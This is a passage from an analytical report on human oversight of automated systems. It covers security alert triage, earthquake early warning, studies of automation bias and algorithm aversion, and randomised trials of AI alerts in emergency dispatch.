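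Learned deferral needs good data on people's mistakes, and few security centres have it. If a centre treats its analysts' past decisions as the true answers, the analysts will appear to have made no mistakes, and the model will defer to them too often. There is also little evidence from this field. Ndichu and colleagues include one such system, Learning to Defer with Human Feedback, among their main studies, but only by making an exception to their rules for unpublished papers.

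The method also assumes that people will stay as accurate as they were in the training data. But experienced analysts leave, and new ones take over. Analysts who used to see a mixture of cases now see only difficult ones, and may get slower or more tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose accuracy changes, and cites other work on deferring to several experts and on allowing for fatigue.

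In some designs, such as *REFINE* (2026), the software may dismiss only the alerts it can safely close, and the rest stay in the analysts' queue. The designers look for the instructions that make the software most accurate while requiring that it dismiss no real threats. They require this because a missed threat leaves an intruder at work, while a false alarm left open only takes some of an analyst's time.

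Designers can't easily verify that software meets the requirement of no missed threats, because they can test it only against attacks they know about. Even if it wrongly dismisses none of 100 known attacks, the true share of attacks it misses could still be as high as 3%. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that imitates analysts' past actions, closing harmless alerts by itself and escalating critical ones. The paper reports a low rate of missed threats for systems of this type, but imitation doesn't solve the problem, because these systems can also copy analysts' mistakes.

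### When the queue is longer than the shift

If a system passes 400 cases a day to a team that can examine 300, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After five days, a new case waits behind 500 others, which is more than a day and a half of work. If analysts hurry, they will probably become less accurate, and the deferral rule depends on their accuracy.

Ndichu and colleagues suggest three measures of the problem: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A manager who tracks only the backlog could miss the fall in accuracy, because a team can clear its backlog by closing alerts carelessly.

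A better approach is to include the team's capacity in the design. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) treats triage as a choice of which alerts to escalate when analysts have limited time, because each needless escalation can delay a serious investigation. It compares three methods on 74,909 analyst-labelled alerts while limiting the escalation of harmless ones. The test data contained only 503 distinct patterns, so the comparison mainly ranks groups of similar alerts. If other centres see as much repetition, one human decision could settle many alerts at once, but a wrong decision would affect all of them.

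Every design also needs a rule for the alerts that nobody gets to. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that the system acts on them. If a person is strictly in the loop, they have no effect. The difference is enormous when staff are short. Suppose analysts can review a quarter of the alerts in the earlier example:

| Unreviewed alerts | Attacks acted on, out of 100 | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
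| Take effect automatically | 96 | 1,079 |
| Have no effect | 22 | 18 |

With the second rule, the agency misses 78 of the 100 attacks, nearly all because nobody looked. At Capita, the device stayed on the network for 58 hours after a correct alert, so a rule that isolated it automatically after an hour without a decision could have helped a lot. The same rule would be dangerous for a hospital's intensive care equipment. An agency therefore has to choose the default separately for each kind of action.

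### Acting first and checking later

Letting the machine act while a person watches removes the wait for approval. It works well when a wrong action causes harm slowly and the person can undo it. For example, an analyst can unblock an internet address, and the block usually causes only inconvenience in the meantime. A dispatcher can call back an ambulance after four minutes, but another patient may have needed it during that time. New Orleans has automated its handling of duplicate crash calls, where a wrong match could hide a separate emergency.

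The person also has to notice the mistake. Legitimate activity caused many of the alerts behind the Illinois centre's automatic blocks. If no one reviews the list of blocked addresses, the centre learns of a mistaken block only when somebody complains, and outsiders may not know whom to complain to. The agency must staff this review even on days when nothing goes wrong.

An audit needs less staff time because reviewers can work through a sample when they are free. It comes too late to help the people in the cases they examine, but it can lead the agency to change a rule before the next case. The sample should include cases in which the system took no action.

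### Earthquake early warning

Sometimes there is no time for a person to approve an action or stop it. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves, followed by slower ones that cause most of the shaking. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the West Coast, detects the first waves and sends a warning to phones ahead of the shaking. Everything between the seismometer and the alert is automated, according to a ShakeAlert scientist in PreventionWeb's *California earthquake puts early warning system to the test*. In the magnitude 6.4 earthquake it covers, some people had 10 seconds' notice, and those closest to the centre may have felt the shaking before the alert arrived.

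Earthquake alerts can leave little time for a human check. On the morning of 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and California warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. A summary by ShakeAlert (2025) lists the predicted warning times as about 7 seconds in Carson City, 12 in Reno and 15 in South Lake Tahoe. If the earthquake had been real and a person had taken 10 seconds to approve the message, Carson City would have had no warning and Reno about two seconds.

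KION (2025), a California broadcaster, reported that the alert reached people nearly 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area and that the agency cancelled it several minutes later. A person could cancel the alert before it misled people for long, but could not stop it from waking or frightening them.

ShakeAlert uses fixed rules in place of a human check. ShakeAlert's description of its algorithms includes these safeguards:

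- One detection method needs signals from at least four stations, and from 40% of the stations nearby.
- A second method needs strong enough ground movement at four or more neighbouring stations, and can raise an alert alone only if it estimates a magnitude of at least 5.5.
- For the first five seconds, alerts go no further than 100 km from the estimated centre, which gives the system time to correct a bad first estimate.

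The system does all this without machine learning, estimating magnitude with fixed formulas and by comparing ground movement with precomputed patterns. The problem of where to put a person arises with any automatic system, even a simple one.

The safeguards failed in December because several stations sent misleading data at the same time. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the system misread data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, the fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a city.

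Requiring four stations to agree is a kind of multiple judgement, and it has the same weakness as two analysts with the same training. Suppose each station has a one in 1,000 chance of a false signal at a given moment. If the stations are independent, the chance that all four give one at once is one in a trillion. But if three of them share a connection that fails just as often, a connection failure and a false signal from the fourth station are enough, and the chance rises to one in a million. The 100 km limit presumably didn't help either, because the estimate stayed at 5.9 and no better data arrived to correct it.

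ShakeAlert's earlier record was good. In *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined the 95 events between October 2019 and September 2023 that the system rated at magnitude 4.5 or above, the threshold for public alerts. All but one were real earthquakes, a positive predictive value of about 99%, although the system located some of them poorly. It also produced no estimate for four earthquakes of that size, all at the edge of its coverage area. Requiring several stations to agree makes detection harder where stations are sparse. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* describes a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off the Californian coast in December 2024 as a challenging test partly for this reason.

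A real earthquake can still cause an unnecessary alert. The USGS set the alert threshold below the level at which damage is likely, in case the system underestimates the magnitude. In June 2026, the system at first overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California, so the warning reached Reno, more than 180 miles away. Palma (2026), in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, quotes Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, who would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. Her preference is reasonable when most people lose only a minute taking cover, but it would be less reasonable if frequent false alarms led people to ignore alerts.

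People still do some checking, either before or after the alert. Staff review ShakeAlert's messages for earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 or above after the warning has gone out, before ShakeAlert forwards them to the USGS for posting online. An authority can also decide beforehand which systems may send alerts. China's earthquake authority requires outside organisations to pass technical tests and a trial period before they distribute its warnings. According to the authority's account in Global Times' *China earthquake authority says institute violated rules over false magnitude-7.7 alert*, an institute in Chengdu used its own unauthorised system in 2026 to send a nationwide warning of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake that was actually magnitude 4.7. The official network had sent alerts to more than 10 million users six seconds after the earthquake struck.

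## How does a machine's advice change human judgement?

The calculations of what a human check adds used a fixed accuracy for the analyst. But people judge a case differently once they have seen a machine's verdict on it. They may accept a wrong verdict, stop looking for what the machine missed, or reject a correct verdict because they don't trust the machine. Any of these can cancel the benefit of having a person check.

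### Automation bias

Researchers call it an error of commission when someone follows a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Some of the clearest measurements of errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

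| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists made fewer mistakes, but even the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions so that 30% were wrong, and a hospital would presumably not keep a real product with that error rate.

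Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 for students) when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the advice would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right in more than about 26% of cases, or 42% for students. Advice can therefore improve accuracy overall even when it causes many errors of commission.

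*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

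The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A security centre may therefore be encouraging analysts to accept wrong verdicts if it lets them accept the AI's verdict with one click but requires a written reason for changing it.

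### Algorithm aversion

According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people reject useful advice from a machine partly because they have little tolerance for its mistakes. An analyst who has seen a detector wrongly flag the same backup server three times may stop trusting its other alerts, though she would forgive a colleague for the same mistake.

People may also reject advice to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which workers make forecasts using an algorithm's signal and their own private information. Less skilled workers would do better to follow the algorithm, but they sometimes override it because following it would suggest that they have nothing to add. The model shows that aversion can be rational for the worker even when it is bad for the employer, but it doesn't measure how often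 this happens. This explanation would fit with the observation in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) that aversion is often stronger among experts, who have more of a reputation to lose.

On average, people's aversion to AI seems to be mild. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from experiments with 76,142 consumers and found an average effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation against AI. The effect varied with the type of AI and what people used it for. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which pooled more than 160 studies, helps to explain the variation. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than a person and the task doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. Both reviews mostly concern what people prefer, which may differ from what a dispatcher does during an emergency call.

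The same person can accept a machine's advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes eight experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people were generally more willing to take advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from another person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. An analyst might therefore accept a wrong score on an unfamiliar type of alert but override a correct one on a type she believes she knows well.

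### The aircraft experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much people rely on advice in a security task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised on five images with feedback, then judged ten more in 7 or 10 seconds each, with some of the aircraft's features partly or fully hidden.

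After each answer, participants usually received a suggestion from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also chose at random whether each suggestion was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

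Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and use of AI. After adjustment for other differences, it was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge are overconfident in it. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. With AI advice, people who got every practice image right switched in 18% of rounds, and those who got none right switched in over 25%. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points.

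These figures measure reliance rather than bias, because they also count switches from a wrong answer to a right one. The advice was right only half the time, even from the "extensively tested" adviser. Participants could not have known this, and they averaged 53% in practice themselves, so it was reasonable to accept help. A better measure is the share of switches that corrected a mistake. Among participants who did poorly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which suggests that knowledge helped them choose when to switch.

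In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The researchers invited cadets from a compulsory course, and the 45% who took part got a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the advice against the image.

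| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer, share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in practice scores, age, sex, AI background, and attitudes to AI. Their 95% ranges are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The true gap may be wider, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably got more first answers right. If first answers were as accurate as the practice answers, wrong advice overturned about 35% of the public's correct answers and 11% of the cadets'.

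Kahn and colleagues describe the figures in the bottom row as algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The counts do not support this. The public's total of 1,592 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the first answer. The advice would have been correct in roughly 800 of those rounds, and the researchers count 718 rejections. Most of these people had presumably given the right answer already and had no reason to change it, so they probably did not reject nine in ten correct suggestions. The experiment is therefore fairly informative about commission but provides very little evidence about aversion. It cannot measure omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

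The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for well-tested advisers as for those still in testing, while the public switched about as often for both. Paying attention to test records makes sense if the records are accurate, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were equally unreliable.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' education, but the researchers did not assign anyone to training. The cadets were better at the task than the public, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the survey in 2025, three years later. Horowitz told the outlet that their training is probably not representative of the average military. The cadets were also not serving analysts, and their wrong answers in the 12-minute survey could not harm anyone.

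### Vincennes and Patriot

The US Navy's AEGIS and the US Army's Patriot are similar air defence systems that can identify and engage targets automatically. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare fatal errors involving each.

In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of an attack, reported a military aircraft that was descending. The West Point study describes this as rejecting the system's output, but the 2024 analysis finds only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If they misread the display under stress, teaching them to trust the machine more would not have helped.

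In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units wrongly classified two coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. In some of the Patriot incidents that year, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Navy training, in contrast, warned crews that the equipment for identifying aircraft might fail. An organisation's rules and drills can push its staff to trust a machine too much or too little, but the two cases involved different crews and circumstances, so they cannot show which approach is safer.

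### Attention, false alarms and lost skill

People have little reason to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's account, which explains over-reliance as a problem of how people divide their attention. Kahn and colleagues cite a supporting review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

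Tesla's Autopilot shows how attention can lapse over a long watch. The company's president admitted that while testing the system in 2016 he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, a driver died when his car failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had been watching a film and had ignored several warnings to hold the wheel. An analyst who supervises automatic blocking at night has a similar job, waiting for a rare failure while nothing seems to need attention. We cannot tell from these examples how fast attention falls during a shift, but an agency could find out by slipping known cases into the queue at different hours.

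*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that frequent false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid. Stopping can be a mistake even when most alerts are false. About 17.8% of the Copenhagen program's alerts were real, well above the 9.1% threshold for acting when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A dispatcher who ignored every alert would therefore be making the worse choice, despite being right four times in five. Where cardiac arrests were ten times rarer, only 2.1% of alerts would be real, and ignoring them would be correct unless the caller gave some other reason for concern.

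The dispatcher usually has other evidence. If an alert has a 17.8% chance of being real and she hears something about 2.2 times as common in false alerts as in real ones, the chance falls below the 9.1% threshold and she would be justified in dismissing the alert. A low rate of obedience therefore doesn't prove aversion. Researchers need to check whether the alerts people dismiss are less likely to be real than the ones they accept.

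People who rely on a machine for months or years may also lose the skill they need when it fails. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that automation had eroded pilots' abilities by leaving them few chances to fly in difficult conditions. They also blame a confusing flurry of warnings, so the crash alone is weak evidence of skill loss. *Trusting the Tool* cites more direct evidence from office work with language models, where people given fluent assistance felt strongly that they understood but learned the least.

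The Copenhagen program missed a quarter of calls because of outages. On those calls, a dispatcher who had come to depend on it would have had to recognise any cardiac arrest without its help.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Researchers have pooled hundreds of comparisons between people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier study. The table gives Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. A positive number means people with AI did better.

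| People with AI compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average an organisation would have got better results by giving the whole task to either the person or the AI, whichever was better. If the better performer's results follow a normal distribution, a g of −0.35 would place the average combined result at roughly the 36th percentile of those results.

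The 2024 average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In a bird-classification experiment with the same set-up, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

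The findings have been fairly stable over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign of improvement. The 2026 result makes that less likely, though only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses are also slightly unfair to the combination of human and AI, because the better performer in a small experiment often owes some of its lead to luck, and a real agency would have to choose between the two in advance.

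In almost all of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI advised and a person made the final decision, so the analysis provides little evidence about deferral or about independent judgements with a third judge. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain could easily be due to chance. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they warn that other features of those experiments could explain this. If an agency's software is already more accurate than its reviewers, showing them the software's advice and letting them decide is probably the wrong way to reduce errors. That arrangement may still be a good way to improve on reviewers alone if the law does not let the software decide.

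### Can a human check make a flawed system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require. He argues that the policies then do harm by making it seem acceptable to use a system that would otherwise look too unreliable or unjust. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame, although the officials who bought the system made the more important decision. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its reviewers can do their job, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public scrutiny before using it.

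The UK Post Office scandal shows that human involvement can offer little protection against a machine's errors. A faulty accounting system, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. For this to happen, many people had to believe the system's figures despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) agrees that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. She is more hopeful, at least about armed forces, because they can test systems thoroughly and control how their staff train and work. She also points out that a person can be responsible without controlling every action. For example, US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer controls the aircraft more safely.

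The best reply to Green is that his argument counts against untested checks, but a tested check can work. Copenhagen's dispatchers prevented many false alerts from sending out ambulances, and without a reviewer there is one fewer chance to stop a flawed system. Green could answer that without the reviewer, the agency might never have got permission to use the system. Whether the check helps therefore depends on what the agency would do if it could not point to one. If it would drop a bad system, the check does harm by keeping the system in use, but if it would use the system anyway, even a mediocre reviewer may help. Either way, an agency shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has measured how many of the machine's errors that reviewer catches.

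### Which remedies work?

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. This helps only partly, because the pathologists and everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and wrong advice still changed some of their correct answers. Relying less on advice also improves accuracy only if people don't reject too many good corrections. In an alert queue, the reviewer already knows that the system flagged the case, so an agency can hide the score or the suggested verdict but not the alert itself.

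The 2024 pooled analysis found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to performance. A more elaborate version did better in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 72 doctors assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted serious errors. Some doctors also saw a general reminder of ChatGPT's measured accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw the advice alone. The trial cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. The traffic light is also a second opinion, so it would help much less if the other models made the same mistakes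 as ChatGPT.

Explanations of an AI's advice have a mixed record, and sometimes raise trust without improving decisions. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can make people trust wrong advice more. The 2024 analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on performance. In the 2026 analysis, studies with explanations showed a larger gain over people working alone, but the analysis could not establish that the explanations caused it. *Trusting the Tool* makes the plausible suggestion that explanations help only if checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. A link to the three log entries behind an alert meets this condition, but a fluent paragraph about why the traffic looks suspicious may not.

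Training in AI does not seem to be enough by itself to stop people from following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors received either flawed or error-free advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 14 points lower with flawed advice. All of the doctors had training, so the trial shows that a lot of bias can remain afterwards, but not whether the training reduced it. Simple warnings may also do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

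*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can modify its output. This added trust improves their accuracy only if the algorithm is more accurate than they are and their changes don't undo its advantage.

**Rotation.** None of these trials tested moving staff between tasks. It could help with the attention and skill problems, because an analyst who spends part of each shift investigating cases without the software gets a break from monitoring and some practice. Rotation also takes time away from the queue, so a centre that tries it should measure accuracy on known cases before and after, and count the alerts that go unread.

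## Does AI help emergency call centres find the most urgent cases?

AI can find some urgent cases that dispatchers miss, but there is little evidence so far that showing dispatchers its output helps them find many more. Two randomised trials have tested this with real patients. One in Copenhagen found no clear benefit, and one in Sweden found a small benefit that was barely statistically significant. Meanwhile, several American call centres have started using AI to identify callers who can wait or who need no emergency help.

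### The Copenhagen trial

The Copenhagen program flagged more cardiac arrests than dispatchers recognised. Blomberg and colleagues tested whether seeing its alerts helped dispatchers recognise more of them. Each time the program flagged a call, a computer randomly showed or hid the alert. When no alert appeared, dispatchers could not tell whether the program had found nothing, its alert was hidden or it had stopped working.

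The researchers then compared the flagged calls that a national registry confirmed as cardiac arrests. They left out some of these, such as repeat calls about the same patient and calls where somebody had already started chest compressions.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests that the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
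| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls in which the dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the P value was .15, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the alerts made no difference. Judging by the counts, the true effect of showing the alert could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.8.

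The trial had very little chance of finding a significant benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, the gap between the program and the dispatchers in an earlier study of recorded calls. But dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests without seeing an alert, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. There was less room for improvement than expected at least partly because the trial included only arrests that the program had flagged, most of which were apparently easy for people to recognise too.

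A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points would need about 3,500 confirmed arrests, more than five times as many as this one had. At Copenhagen's pace, collecting that many would take about seven years. The result therefore shows that the alerts did not help enormously, but they may still have helped.

The alerts don't seem to have made dispatchers much faster either. Dispatchers who could see the alert recognised the cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the program hid it. In most calls, something other than the alert probably convinced the dispatcher. Dispatchers may have spent those seconds asking whether the patient was breathing. The times varied so much between calls that the trial could have missed an average gain of up to about 15 seconds.

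Recognising a cardiac arrest also doesn't always lead to chest compressions. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 arrests but gave CPR instructions in only 206 calls. Some callers could not reach the patient, and more than a quarter of callers were health workers, who may not have needed instructions. The trial did not compare how many patients survived.

The program raised 4,283 false alerts, but acting on every alert, including the hidden ones, would have increased ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. The increase is small because dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac arrest response in about 65% of the calls with false alerts. These calls were therefore often about people who sounded extremely ill but whose hearts had not stopped.

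Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and regret not giving them more training. But dispatchers missed only 22 cardiac arrests despite an alert, so better compliance could have helped them recognise at most 22 more. It could also have saved more time, because acting on each alert immediately would have meant recognising the other arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

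The researchers also suggest that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would hide some of the alerts' benefit. Dispatchers could also become worse at recognising arrests without an alert, because once they are used to the alerts they may take the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### The Swedish ambulance trial

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a different kind of help, for when an ambulance became free and two or more patients were waiting for it. Their trial, MADLAD, ran at two Swedish dispatch centres, in Uppsala and Västmanland, between February 2021 and December 2024. Nurses had already spoken to the patients and decided that they needed an ambulance, but without lights and sirens.

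The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. The software calculated a risk score for each patient, then randomly either marked the one with the highest score or showed nothing. In either case, the dispatcher discussed the patients with the nurses and chose who would get the ambulance. Dispatchers were supposed to leave out any ambulance shortage in which something other than the risk score should determine the choice, for example if one patient was much closer or was lying outdoors in the cold.

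The software based its scores on the patient's age and sex, the answers that the nurse had recorded, and the nurse's notes. It estimated how likely each of four things was:

- The ambulance crew would find something abnormal in their first check of the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness.
- The crew would drive to hospital with lights and sirens.
- The crew would give treatment before reaching hospital.
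- A hospital would admit the patient within 72 hours, or the patient would die within 30 days.

The combined score gave these a weight of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

Spangler and colleagues judged whether the ambulance had gone to the sickest patient using the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals calculate from vital signs such as pulse and temperature. The crews who measured the vital signs did not know whether the dispatcher had seen a marker. Any choice counted as correct when the patients had equal scores, so a dispatcher choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time.

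In 1,245 ambulance shortages, the first ambulance went to the sicker patient 68.3% of the time with the marker and 62.5% without it, a difference of about one more correct choice in every 17 shortages. The odds of a correct choice were 28% higher with the marker (odds ratio 1.28, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.63). That interval ranges from no benefit to a gain of nearly 11 percentage points.

Dispatchers beat random choice by 6.8 points without the marker and by 12.6 points with it. The low score without the marker may just reflect how hard it is to compare patients by telephone, or dispatchers may have considered needs that vital signs don't capture, such as severe pain. Spangler and colleagues got a similar result with a second measure, based on what happened to patients in the ambulance and at hospital, but that measure was close to what the software had learned to predict.

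The main result is fragile. The researchers had planned for 1,500 shortages but stopped early because they needed to include the trial in a doctoral thesis. Stopping early makes the estimate less precise, but this reason is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good. The researchers also filled in missing vital signs with repeated statistical estimates that involve random numbers, and they report that a different set of random numbers can make the result lose its statistical significance.

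Some dispatchers also seem to have got around the randomisation. In 350 of the 1,845 comparisons, they ran another comparison with the same patients before sending any of them an ambulance. The first attempt had no marker in 200 of these 350 cases, compared with about 175 expected by chance. Spangler and colleagues suspect that dispatchers who got no marker tried again in the hope of getting one. The researchers excluded these comparisons, and the remaining groups had similar patients, but the exclusions may still have biased the result. The repeated attempts also suggest that the dispatchers wanted the advice.

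### When dispatchers followed the marker

Seeing the marker made dispatchers more likely to send the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score. They did so in 80.9% of cases when they could see it, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't. The software gave priority more often than dispatchers did to patients with breathing difficulties or infections, and to elderly people who were generally unwell.

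Dispatchers would have chosen the sickest patient more often still if they had always followed the marker. The marked patient was the sickest in 72.2% of cases, while the dispatchers' final choice was the sickest in 68.3%. Dispatchers overruled the marker about 126 times, for a net loss of about 26 correct choices. Some may have had good reasons that the vital signs did not reflect.

The marker's colour showed how confident the software was, red for high confidence and orange for low. The colour was informative, but dispatchers made almost no use of it:

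| | Red | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| The marked patient was the sickest | 78.5% | 67.4% |
| The dispatcher followed the marker | 81.7% | 80.3% |

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the software had decided the red cases and the dispatchers had kept the orange ones. The ambulance would have gone to the sickest patient in 71.8% of cases, almost the same as if the software had decided everything. This form of deferral would have left roughly half of the decisions to people with almost no loss of accuracy. It was no more accurate than the software alone, though, so the dispatchers' judgement added no benefit in these cases that the trial could measure.

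Dispatchers also decided faster with the marker, sending the ambulance a median of 96 seconds after the comparison, versus 202 seconds without it. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation.

The trial found no clear change over time in how often dispatchers followed the marker. However, the best estimate was that the odds of following it fell by 2% a month, which would add up to about a fifth over a year. The trial therefore cannot rule out a slow loss of trust.

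### Why might the two trials differ?

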